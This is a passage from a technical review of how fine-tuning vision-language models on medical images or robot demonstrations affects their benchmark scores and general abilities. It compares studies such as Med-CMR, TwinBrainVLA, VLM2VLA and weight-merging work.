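| PMC-VQA (figures from medical papers) | 53.7 → 54.9 | 53.9 → 55.0 |
| GMAI-MMBench (many kinds of medical image) | 40.8 → 41.5 | 41.7 → 44.0 |
| MMMU, medical subjects | 56.7 → 55.3 | 62.7 → 56.7 |

The drops on MMMU are small. Its validation set has 150 medical questions, so the 3B model answered two fewer correctly and the 7B model nine fewer. By McNemar's test, a net loss of nine is significant only if at most 21 answers switched between right and wrong. The 7B model's starting score is also uncertain. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?*, measured 53.8% for the same base model on MMMU's medical questions, 9 points below the score used here.

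Still, gains of 20 to 31 points on SLAKE and PathVQA came with no gain on MMMU. Some of the gains may come from learning the expected answer format, since the untrained 7B model scored lower than the untrained 3B model on both medical datasets. These datasets also may not require much reasoning. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) reports that models trained to write out their reasoning were not consistently better on medical image benchmarks, and concludes that most of these benchmarks mainly test knowledge.

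Lingshu, another medical model built on Qwen2.5-VL, shows a similar pattern. In tests by Liu, Pan and colleagues, Lingshu-7B beat its base model on all seven medical test sets. Its lead was 19.7 points on SLAKE but only 2.0 on MedXpertQA, which has many questions that require complex reasoning.

### Med-CMR: multiple choice and open questions

*Med-CMR* (Gong, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test built from published case reports and research articles. Some questions depend on small or subtle details in an image. Others ask the model to predict how a disease will develop, say what caused a finding, or identify a rare case. The test has 16,655 five-option multiple-choice questions and 3,998 open-ended questions.

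A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, grades the open answers for consistency, coherence, visual accuracy and agreement with the correct answer. The last two count four times as much as the others:

$$S = \frac{s_{\text{cons}} + s_{\text{coh}} + 4s_{\text{vis}} + 4s_{\text{gt}}}{10}$$

The table compares four medical models with their general counterparts. Multiple-choice scores are percentages, and open-ended scores are out of 100.

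| General model → medical model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Correctness part of the open-ended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Lingshu-7B | 31.1 → 27.3 | 34.0 → 40.9 | 19.2 → 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B → Lingshu-32B | 33.4 → 30.5 | 41.2 → 43.0 | 26.7 → 28.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma-4B | 26.0 → 14.9 | 28.1 → 32.1 | 13.1 → 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B → MedGemma-27B | 37.1 → 28.9 | 35.4 → 31.5 | 20.0 → 17.6 |

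All four medical models scored 2.9 to 11.1 points lower on multiple-choice questions, but three scored higher on open questions. More fluent writing can't fully explain those gains, because the correctness scores rose too.

Gong and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning adds medical knowledge but weakens general reasoning about images. To support this, they read 300 multiple-choice questions that a 27B or 32B general model had answered correctly and its medical counterpart had not. The medical models often missed a subtle visual detail or jumped from a few striking features to a typical diagnosis. But they didn't read the questions that only the medical models answered correctly, where the general models may have made the same kinds of mistakes.

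The question selection is less of a concern for the smaller Qwen pair, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Lingshu-7B. Questions were removed if both of these models and an older medical model, LLaVA-Med, answered them correctly. This takes the same number of correct answers away from Qwen and Lingshu, so it can widen the gap between them in percentage points but can't change which model is ahead.

### Lost reasoning or a lost answer format?

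A response bias would also produce these different results for the two question formats. MedGemma-4B scored 14.9%, well below the 20% expected from guessing, and with more than 16,000 questions the gap can't be due to chance. The wrong options could be part of the reason, since people chose them to be tempting. But the scoring software looks for answers that match a fixed pattern, so it may also have missed many of MedGemma's answers.

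MedGemma-4B also scored below chance in another test. In *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that it answered 14.3% of five-option questions about skin conditions correctly. LLaVA-Med scored 1.6%, which they attribute to its limited ability to follow instructions.

Kang and colleagues also showed how medical training can cause such scores. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision to produce short descriptions of skin, blood-cell and breast images, and then gave it multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy rose from 39.1% to 61.6% when every training image came with the same instruction, but fell to 19.5% when each came with one of 58 instructions chosen at random. The second model tended to list features, such as "plaque, scale", instead of answering the question. Both runs used the same images and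 descriptions, so a lack of medical training data can't explain the difference. The researchers had frozen the language model, so the changed image vectors must have caused the behaviour.

Gong and colleagues partly tested for a format effect in Med-CMR by taking 500 multiple-choice questions that had favoured the general models and asking them again without the answer options. Lingshu-32B then scored higher than its base model, so its lower multiple-choice scores probably don't reflect missing medical knowledge. Some reversal was likely anyway, because the general models' advantage on questions selected this way was partly luck. Ranking the five options by the model's probabilities would be a better test.

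MedGemma-27B still scored lower than Gemma on the 500 rewritten questions, and it also did worse on Med-CMR's regular open questions. This is the strongest sign in Med-CMR of a real loss of medical reasoning, but other tests suggest the opposite. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,089 published cases, revealing the images and clinical details in stages. On a scale from 0 to 2, MedGemma-27B's diagnoses scored 0.606 and Gemma's 0.591. The smaller MedGemma also scored slightly higher, 0.485 to 0.435.

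MedGemma-27B is clearly better than Gemma on text-only medical questions. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that it averaged 66.0% on four multiple-choice tests, compared with 58.7% for Gemma, but lost 1.9 points on general tests. MedGemma-27B has text-only and image-reading versions, so these results may not apply to the model tested on Med-CMR. Still, medical training didn't prevent the model from choosing among options, at least in text.

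### A change of wording can reverse the comparison

In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma-4B and LLaVA with LLaVA-Med. They used four yes-or-no tasks, which they ordered from easy to hard: finding brain tumours in MRI scans, pneumonia in chest X-rays, melanoma in skin images and invasive breast cancer in tissue samples. Each task had 100 images, half of them showing the disease.

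The researchers asked about every image using six wordings, with and without the instruction to answer in one word. GPT-5.1 then marked each answer as correct, incorrect or refused, counting any answer without a clear verdict as refused. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six wordings. The averages in the last two rows come from the paper's detailed results, which differ slightly from its summary.

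| | Gemma | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, one word | 60 | 79 | 69 | 58 |
| Pneumonia, one word | 45 | 70 | 56 | 50 |
| Skin cancer, one word | 32 | 58 | 50 | 49 |
| Breast cancer, one word | 41 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| **Average, one word** | **44.5** | **64.3** | **56.5** | **51.8** |
| **Average, no length limit** | **46.7** | **43.8** | **16.5** | **47.0** |

With one-word answers, MedGemma led Gemma by 20 points and LLaVA-Med trailed LLaVA by 5. Without the limit, MedGemma fell slightly behind and LLaVA-Med led by 30 points. Refusals account for much of the change. MedGemma almost never refused when limited to one word, but refused 36% of the time without the limit. LLaVA's refusal rate rose from zero to 72% when the limit was removed. Someone who tested a model in only one format could conclude that medical training helps or that it harms, depending on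 the format.

Smaller changes to the prompt also affected accuracy. On the pneumonia images, MedGemma was correct 56% of the time when "Pneumonia" was option A and 75% when it was option B. LLaVA-Med scored exactly 50% with all six one-word prompts, because it gave the same answer for every image.

McLaughlin and colleagues conclude, partly from F1 scores, that medical fine-tuning gives no consistent advantage. F1 is a poor guide here because a model that always answers "yes" on a balanced yes-or-no test gets an F1 of 67. It finds every case, and half of its answers are correct. On breast cancer, Gemma has a higher F1 than MedGemma, 51 to 38, although it gave fewer correct answers. In the one-word results, MedGemma gave more correct answers than Gemma on all four tasks, though it was close to chance on breast cancer.

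The same problem affects their test for hidden knowledge. They had each model describe an image freely and then asked GPT-5.1 for a diagnosis based only on the description. Gemma's F1 on skin cancer rose from 42 to 65, which they count as partial recovery of diagnostic information. But 65 is no better than the score from always answering "yes", and Gemma's original score was low partly because it had refused 37% of the questions. The gain may have come only from GPT-5.1 always giving a verdict.

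### What the models can detect in the images

To find out whether the vision encoder was at fault, McLaughlin and colleagues measured how well its vectors separate diseased from healthy images. They used the silhouette score. For an image whose vector lies at an average distance $a$ from others of its own class and $b$ from those of the other class, the score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means that the two clusters are distinct, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The average was 0.10 for brain scans and 0.026 for chest X-rays, and LLaVA-Med's encoder was not consistently better than LLaVA's. Even when the score is low, the vectors may still contain information about the disease. If the disease changes only a few of the thousand or so numbers in a vector, the clusters overlap almost completely, but a classifier could still use those numbers to tell the images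 apart.

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) trained such a classifier on the vectors in the last layer of the language backbone. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two medical models built from it, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. The task was detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on X-rays where radiologists had marked it.

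Performance in the table is the probability that a classifier scores a random X-ray with a collapsed lung higher than a random X-ray without one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Collapsed lungs the model reported | Classifier performance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 of 432 | 0.716 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0 of 432 | 0.746 |
| Lingshu-7B | 86% of 432 | 0.851 |

Qwen's internal vectors therefore contained information about collapsed lungs that never affected its answers. HuatuoGPT answered "no" every time even after medical training.

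Lingshu became better at telling cases from non-cases, as well as more likely to answer "yes". Kale and Bajwa ranked another set of X-rays by how strongly each model leaned towards "yes". The probability of ranking a case above a non-case was 0.586 for Qwen and 0.841 for Lingshu. Leaning towards "yes" equally on every image wouldn't change this number, so medical training must have made Lingshu's answers depend more on the relevant signs. Lingshu still lost 3.8 points on Med-CMR's multiple-choice questions, so better detection of a disease doesn't guarantee better results on questions that also require reasoning.

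### How closely related are the pairs?

Some of the medical models in these comparisons were not built directly from the "base models" they are compared with. McLaughlin and colleagues compared version 1.6 of LLaVA with a LLaVA-Med based on version 1.5. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025), MedGemma-4B started from the pretrained Gemma 3, before instruction tuning, and then had its own further training. MedGemma and the instruction-tuned Gemma used for comparison therefore share a starting point, but neither was built from the other. MedGemma may never have had some of the abilities it appears to have lost.

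The Qwen pairs are closer, but comparing them still doesn't reveal which part of the training caused a change. In Li and colleagues' controlled runs, training on microscopy and surgery questions lowered general scores by less than a point, so training on medical images doesn't have to do much harm. But Li and colleagues didn't test difficult medical reasoning.

The amount of training data also varies widely. Infi-Med used 150,000 examples, while MedGemma's vision encoder alone was trained on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, mixed with a much larger share of general data. MedGemma's developers also used reinforcement learning instead of SFT for the final training on images, because they found that it generalised better. MedGemma-4B scored 47.3% on the full MMMU, against 48.8% for Gemma. MedGemma's deficit on Med-CMR is much larger but, given how the model was trained, is poor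 evidence about fine-tuning on small or narrow data.

Any of these models may also have been trained on some of the test material, because Med-CMR's questions come from published articles that could have been in the general models' pretraining data. If further training made a medical model forget an article, its score would fall even if its reasoning had not changed.

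## Robot data: models that lose the ability to answer questions

Robot training changes the form of a model's answers more than any other training covered so far. The medical models still had to answer in words, but a robot needs movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further to control a robot. It receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs the arm's next movements. It learns from demonstrations, which people usually record by steering the robot remotely.

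Developers start from a VLM because they hope its general knowledge will help the robot handle objects and follow instructions that don't appear in the demonstrations. If the model forgot that knowledge during fine-tuning, the robot would lose this benefit.

### From words to movements

OpenVLA, a widely used open model, divides the range of each movement into steps and assigns the steps to tokens that the language model almost never uses. The backbone then predicts movements the same way it predicts words.

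Many newer models add a second network, called an action head, which reads the backbone's internal vectors $H$ and outputs the movements as numbers. A common training method is flow matching. It mixes a demonstrated movement $a_1$ with random noise $a_0$ to get $a_t = (1-t)\,a_0 + t\,a_1$, and trains the head $v$ to predict the direction from the noise to the movement:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|v(a_t, t, H) - (a_1 - a_0)\right\|^2\right]$$

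To control the robot, the head starts from noise and follows its own predictions for a few steps. The training loss has no term for words, so if the backbone is trainable, training can change $H$ in any way that helps the head, even if the output matrix can no longer turn the vectors in $H$ into sentences.

### A score of 0.04% on yes-or-no questions

*TwinBrainVLA* measures the loss of performance in two Qwen models. After training on robot data alone, Qwen3-VL-4B's score on POPE fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. That is far below chance, so the model had almost certainly stopped answering "yes" or "no", and the score is weak evidence of whether it could still recognise the objects.

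In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a mathematics problem to a Qwen3-VL-4B model trained on robot data. Its answer began with a sensible phrase and then became repetitive nonsense. The model also failed to converse when the prompt contained no image, so the trouble wasn't limited to vision.

These models can still use language as input. In LIBERO Goal, a set of simulated tasks, the same scene can call for different actions depending on the instruction. One such model succeeded 97.4% of the time with instructions, while a version trained without them succeeded 9.8% of the time. The first model must have told the instructions apart, but it had seen them in training and may have learned only those few.

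In many robot datasets, though, a model can infer the task from the scene alone. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the model succeeded 44.6% of the time when trained without instructions, compared with 47.8% when trained with them. Training on such data does little to preserve a model's understanding of language.

Lian and colleagues' method adds a term to the training loss that makes the instruction easier to predict from the model's action vectors. In their published examples, the model trained this way could still solve the mathematics problem. They attribute this to the stronger link between language and action. A simpler explanation is that the new term has the same gradient as an ordinary next-token loss on the instruction, so the model keeps training on text.

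### Mixing in general questions: opposite results

Mixing other questions into the ImageNet data had helped Li and colleagues. *TwinBrainVLA* tries a similar remedy, mixing general visual questions and robot data in equal parts. The paper still describes a steep fall on all four tests (POPE, SEED-Bench, ScienceQA and MME), though it plots the results without giving the numbers.

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. They started from the same base model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, and used only one image-and-text example for every six robot examples. Scores are percentages, and ERQA tests reasoning about physical scenes.

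| Test | Base model | Robot data only | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 89.7 | 0.0 | 88.5 |
| AI2D | 81.6 | 0.0 | 78.7 |
| MMMU | 51.7 | 0.0 | 46.2 |
| TextVQA | 78.0 | 0.0 | 72.0 |
| ScienceQA | 92.7 | 0.0 | 79.4 |
| ChartQA | 76.8 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| ERQA | 40.0 | 0.0 | 40.8 |

The mixture clearly prevented a collapse, but the model still lost 13 points on ScienceQA and almost 18 on ChartQA. The gain on ERQA equals about three of its 400 questions. Cai and colleagues measured these scores before the last stage of training, which adapts the model to a particular robot using movement data alone. At least one version of that stage trains the whole model again, so the model that controls the towel-folding robot may have lost much of the ability shown in the table.

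The two groups trained their models differently. Cai and colleagues first taught the VLM to predict movements through added tokens, then froze it while training a flow-matching head on its vectors. Freezing can't explain why the model kept its language ability, because the version trained without image-and-text data went through the same two steps and scored zero on everything.

The amount of general data may matter more than its share. Cai and colleagues had over 80 million image-and-text examples, some made from robot pictures. They used 32,768 examples per training update, of which about 4,700 would have been image-and-text examples. The main models in *TwinBrainVLA* used 256 examples per update. If the mixing test used the same number, each update included 128 general questions.

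Even so, a model that is trained on general questions until the last step should be able to answer in the right form. The failure might be due to the weight of the text loss relative to the movement loss, which the paper doesn't state. Equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal influence. *StarVLA* (2026), which describes the software used in these experiments, reports that training on movements alone causes forgetting within thousands of steps and that mixing in visual tasks counteracts it.

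Results for other mixed models also vary. According to *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), one model's MMMU score had fallen from 58.6% to 53.1% by the end of training. Its scores on visual questions fell early and then partly recovered, much like those of the model that learned to count. But π0.5, a robot model whose training also included image-and-text data, scored 0.0% on POPE in Cai and colleagues' tests.

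Another approach is to block the action head's gradients from reaching the backbone. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, calls an experiment with this method the clearest controlled result on the subject. In that experiment, an ordinary action head damaged the backbone. Blocking the head's gradients and adding image-and-text data made training faster and improved generalisation.

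*TwinBrainVLA* addresses this loss by keeping a frozen copy of the VLM beside the trainable one, which can use the frozen copy's internal vectors. Success on four simulated tasks rose from 55.2% to 64.5%. A version with both copies trainable reached 58.8%, so part of the gain came from having a second network. The remaining 5.7 points suggest that the old knowledge helps the robot, but the design requires running two VLMs.

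### Movements written as ordinary text

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, avoided both the action head and the extra data. Their model, VLM2VLA, writes its movements as text, in three steps:

1. It names the next subtask, such as moving to the carrot.
2. It describes the motion in words, such as "mostly down and slightly forward".
3. It writes a list of numbers for the distances along three axes and for whether the gripper is open.

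The researchers made the training data by using Gemini 2.5 to divide existing demonstrations into subtasks and describe each one, at a total cost of about $900. They then trained Gemma-3-12B on this data for one epoch with rank-16 LoRA. They reasoned that small changes to the weights should be enough because the base model already assigns fairly high probability to such text.

They also trained a version that replaced the digits 0 to 9 with Gemma's ten least likely tokens. The table compares both versions with OpenVLA, which started from a different VLM, Prismatic. Scores are percentages.

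| Test | Prismatic | OpenVLA | Gemma | VLM2VLA | VLM2VLA with rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 35.0 | 26.3 | 46.0 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| MMStar | 38.8 | 0 | 46.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| AI2D | 54.6 | 0 | 78.5 | 74.0 | 74.1 |
| OCRBench | 32.0 | 0 | 75.0 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| DocVQA | 17.5 | 0 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| ChartQA | 16.7 | 0 | 55.1 | 58.3 | 41.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 30.8 | 0 | 50.6 | 43.3 | 44.5 |

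VLM2VLA kept at least 85% of Gemma's score on every test, though it lost 11 points on OCRBench. The version with rare tokens did about as well, except on ChartQA, which often needs numbers. Hancock and colleagues conclude that LoRA was mainly responsible for preserving the scores.

That is plausible, but the rare-token version still wrote its subtasks and motion plans in English, so it also kept training on ordinary text. Training on text isn't enough by itself to preserve the ability to answer questions, since ECoT, a relative of OpenVLA that writes out its reasoning before moving, scored at or near zero on most tests. Training all of Gemma's weights on the same text would separate the effect of LoRA from the effect of the data, but the paper doesn't include that run.

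The testing software can also greatly change these comparisons. MolmoAct, another robot model, scored 2.0% on AI2D in tests by Hancock and colleagues and 72.0% in tests by Cai and colleagues.

### What the robot trials showed

Hancock and colleagues ran 840 trials with four models on a real robot arm. OpenVLA, which had learned from a much larger set of demonstrations, did best on the two familiar tasks, picking up a carrot and putting it on a plate.

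VLM2VLA did better on new kinds of instruction. It could often pick up the carrot when the instruction was in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi, although its robot training contained none of these languages. In another task, it had to lift the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data. It succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, while OpenVLA and ECoT almost never succeeded.

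The rare-token version succeeded in 30% of the Ash Ketchum trials, with 9 successes to the other version's 18. A gap that large would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred. The two versions scored similarly on most question tests, so keeping the ability to answer questions doesn't guarantee that a robot can use that knowledge when it moves.

The comparison with OpenVLA is less controlled, because VLM2VLA started from a larger and stronger VLM, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked after each action whether the subtask was complete. VLM2VLA also took a median of 6.1 seconds to produce a set of movements and couldn't rotate the gripper.

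### Learning rate, trained weights and output form

No two of these groups changed just one setting. The rates for *TwinBrainVLA* are those of its main models.

| Training | Form of movement | Weights trained in the VLM | Learning rate | General data | Language scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TwinBrainVLA*, mixed | Separate action head | Not restricted to LoRA | 10⁻⁵ | Half | Fell steeply |
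| Cai and colleagues, robot only | Numbers from added tokens | Not restricted to LoRA | Not given | None | Zero |
| Cai and colleagues, mixed | Numbers from added tokens | Not restricted to LoRA | Not given | One seventh | Mostly kept |
| Hancock and colleagues | Text | LoRA | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | None | Mostly kept |
| Hancock and colleagues, rare tokens | Text with replaced digits | LoRA | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | None | Mostly kept |

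Every run that kept its language scores included some text in its training data, either general questions or written plans. One run with text still failed, so text seems to help but isn't enough on its own. Training a robot model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which worked in Li and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, would show whether slower training helps here too. With an action head and no text loss, a lower rate might only delay the damage, because nothing in the loss pulls the vectors back towards words.

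The closest evidence on learning rates comes from Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*. They took a model that could already control a simulated robot and fine-tuned it on one more task, using about 45 demonstrations. As training went on, the model got worse at 20 earlier tasks. With too much training, it also began to fail at the new task under the conditions it was trained on. Carefully tuning the learning rate and the number of steps did not remove the overfitting.

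These were all robot tasks, so we can't tell from them whether a low rate would protect question answering. The result does show that a small set of demonstrations can cause forgetting even when the output form stays the same.

### Putting the old weights back

To remedy this, Yadav and colleagues averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning, much as other groups had done to restore text ability in VLMs. On real robots, the averaged models had about 40% higher success on unseen variations of the new task than the best earlier methods, and they kept more of their earlier robot skills. Averaging the language backbone alone was often enough.

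Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, used merging to restore language itself. They started with PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, and two robot models built from it, π0-FAST and π0.5. For each weight matrix, they split the change made by robot training into separate directions using singular value decomposition, and chose how much of each to keep:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$$

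Here the vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ define direction $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is its size. Setting every $\alpha_k$ to 0 gives the original VLM, and setting them all to 1 gives the robot model. Aissi and colleagues learned the $\alpha_k$ values from robot movements and captions that PaliGemma generated. The table shows accuracy on VQAv2 and success rates on three sets of LIBERO tasks, in per cent.

| Model | VQAv2 | Spatial | Goal | Object |
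|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Keeping 90% of every change | 9.0 | 5.0 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Keeping 50% of every change | 21.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping 30% of every change | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned values | 28.9 | 61.2 | 73.1 | 79.8 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| Learned values | 48.7 | 89.3 | 88.1 | 93.3 |

With learned values, π0.5 recovered most of PaliGemma's accuracy on visual questions and kept nearly all of its robot skill. Uniform averaging worked badly for π0-FAST, where undoing a tenth of every change ruined its control of the robot without improving its answers. In Ratzlaff and colleagues' experiments, undoing a twentieth fully restored a VLM's arithmetic. Robot training seems to have damaged language ability much more than the fine-tuning in those experiments did, though the models and tests differ.

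Aissi and colleagues show that one set of weights can both answer questions and control a robot, but the recovery doesn't prove that the robot model's weights still held the ability to answer questions. Suppose robot training had added pure noise to the weights and erased all language ability. Shrinking that noise towards zero would still restore the ability, because the formula starts with the original VLM's weights. The captions used to learn the values also provide help from PaliGemma.

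The output of the robot model π0.5 is better evidence that it could still recognise some of what it saw. Before merging, it wrote broken captions that still contained fitting words, such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot". However, its training had included language as well as movements.

A stronger test would not use the old weights. Researchers could freeze a robot model's backbone, train only a new output matrix on a few hundred visual questions, and test the model on questions about other subjects. If its accuracy recovered quickly, the knowledge must have remained in the backbone. If not, the knowledge might be gone, or it might be in a form that a single matrix can't decode.
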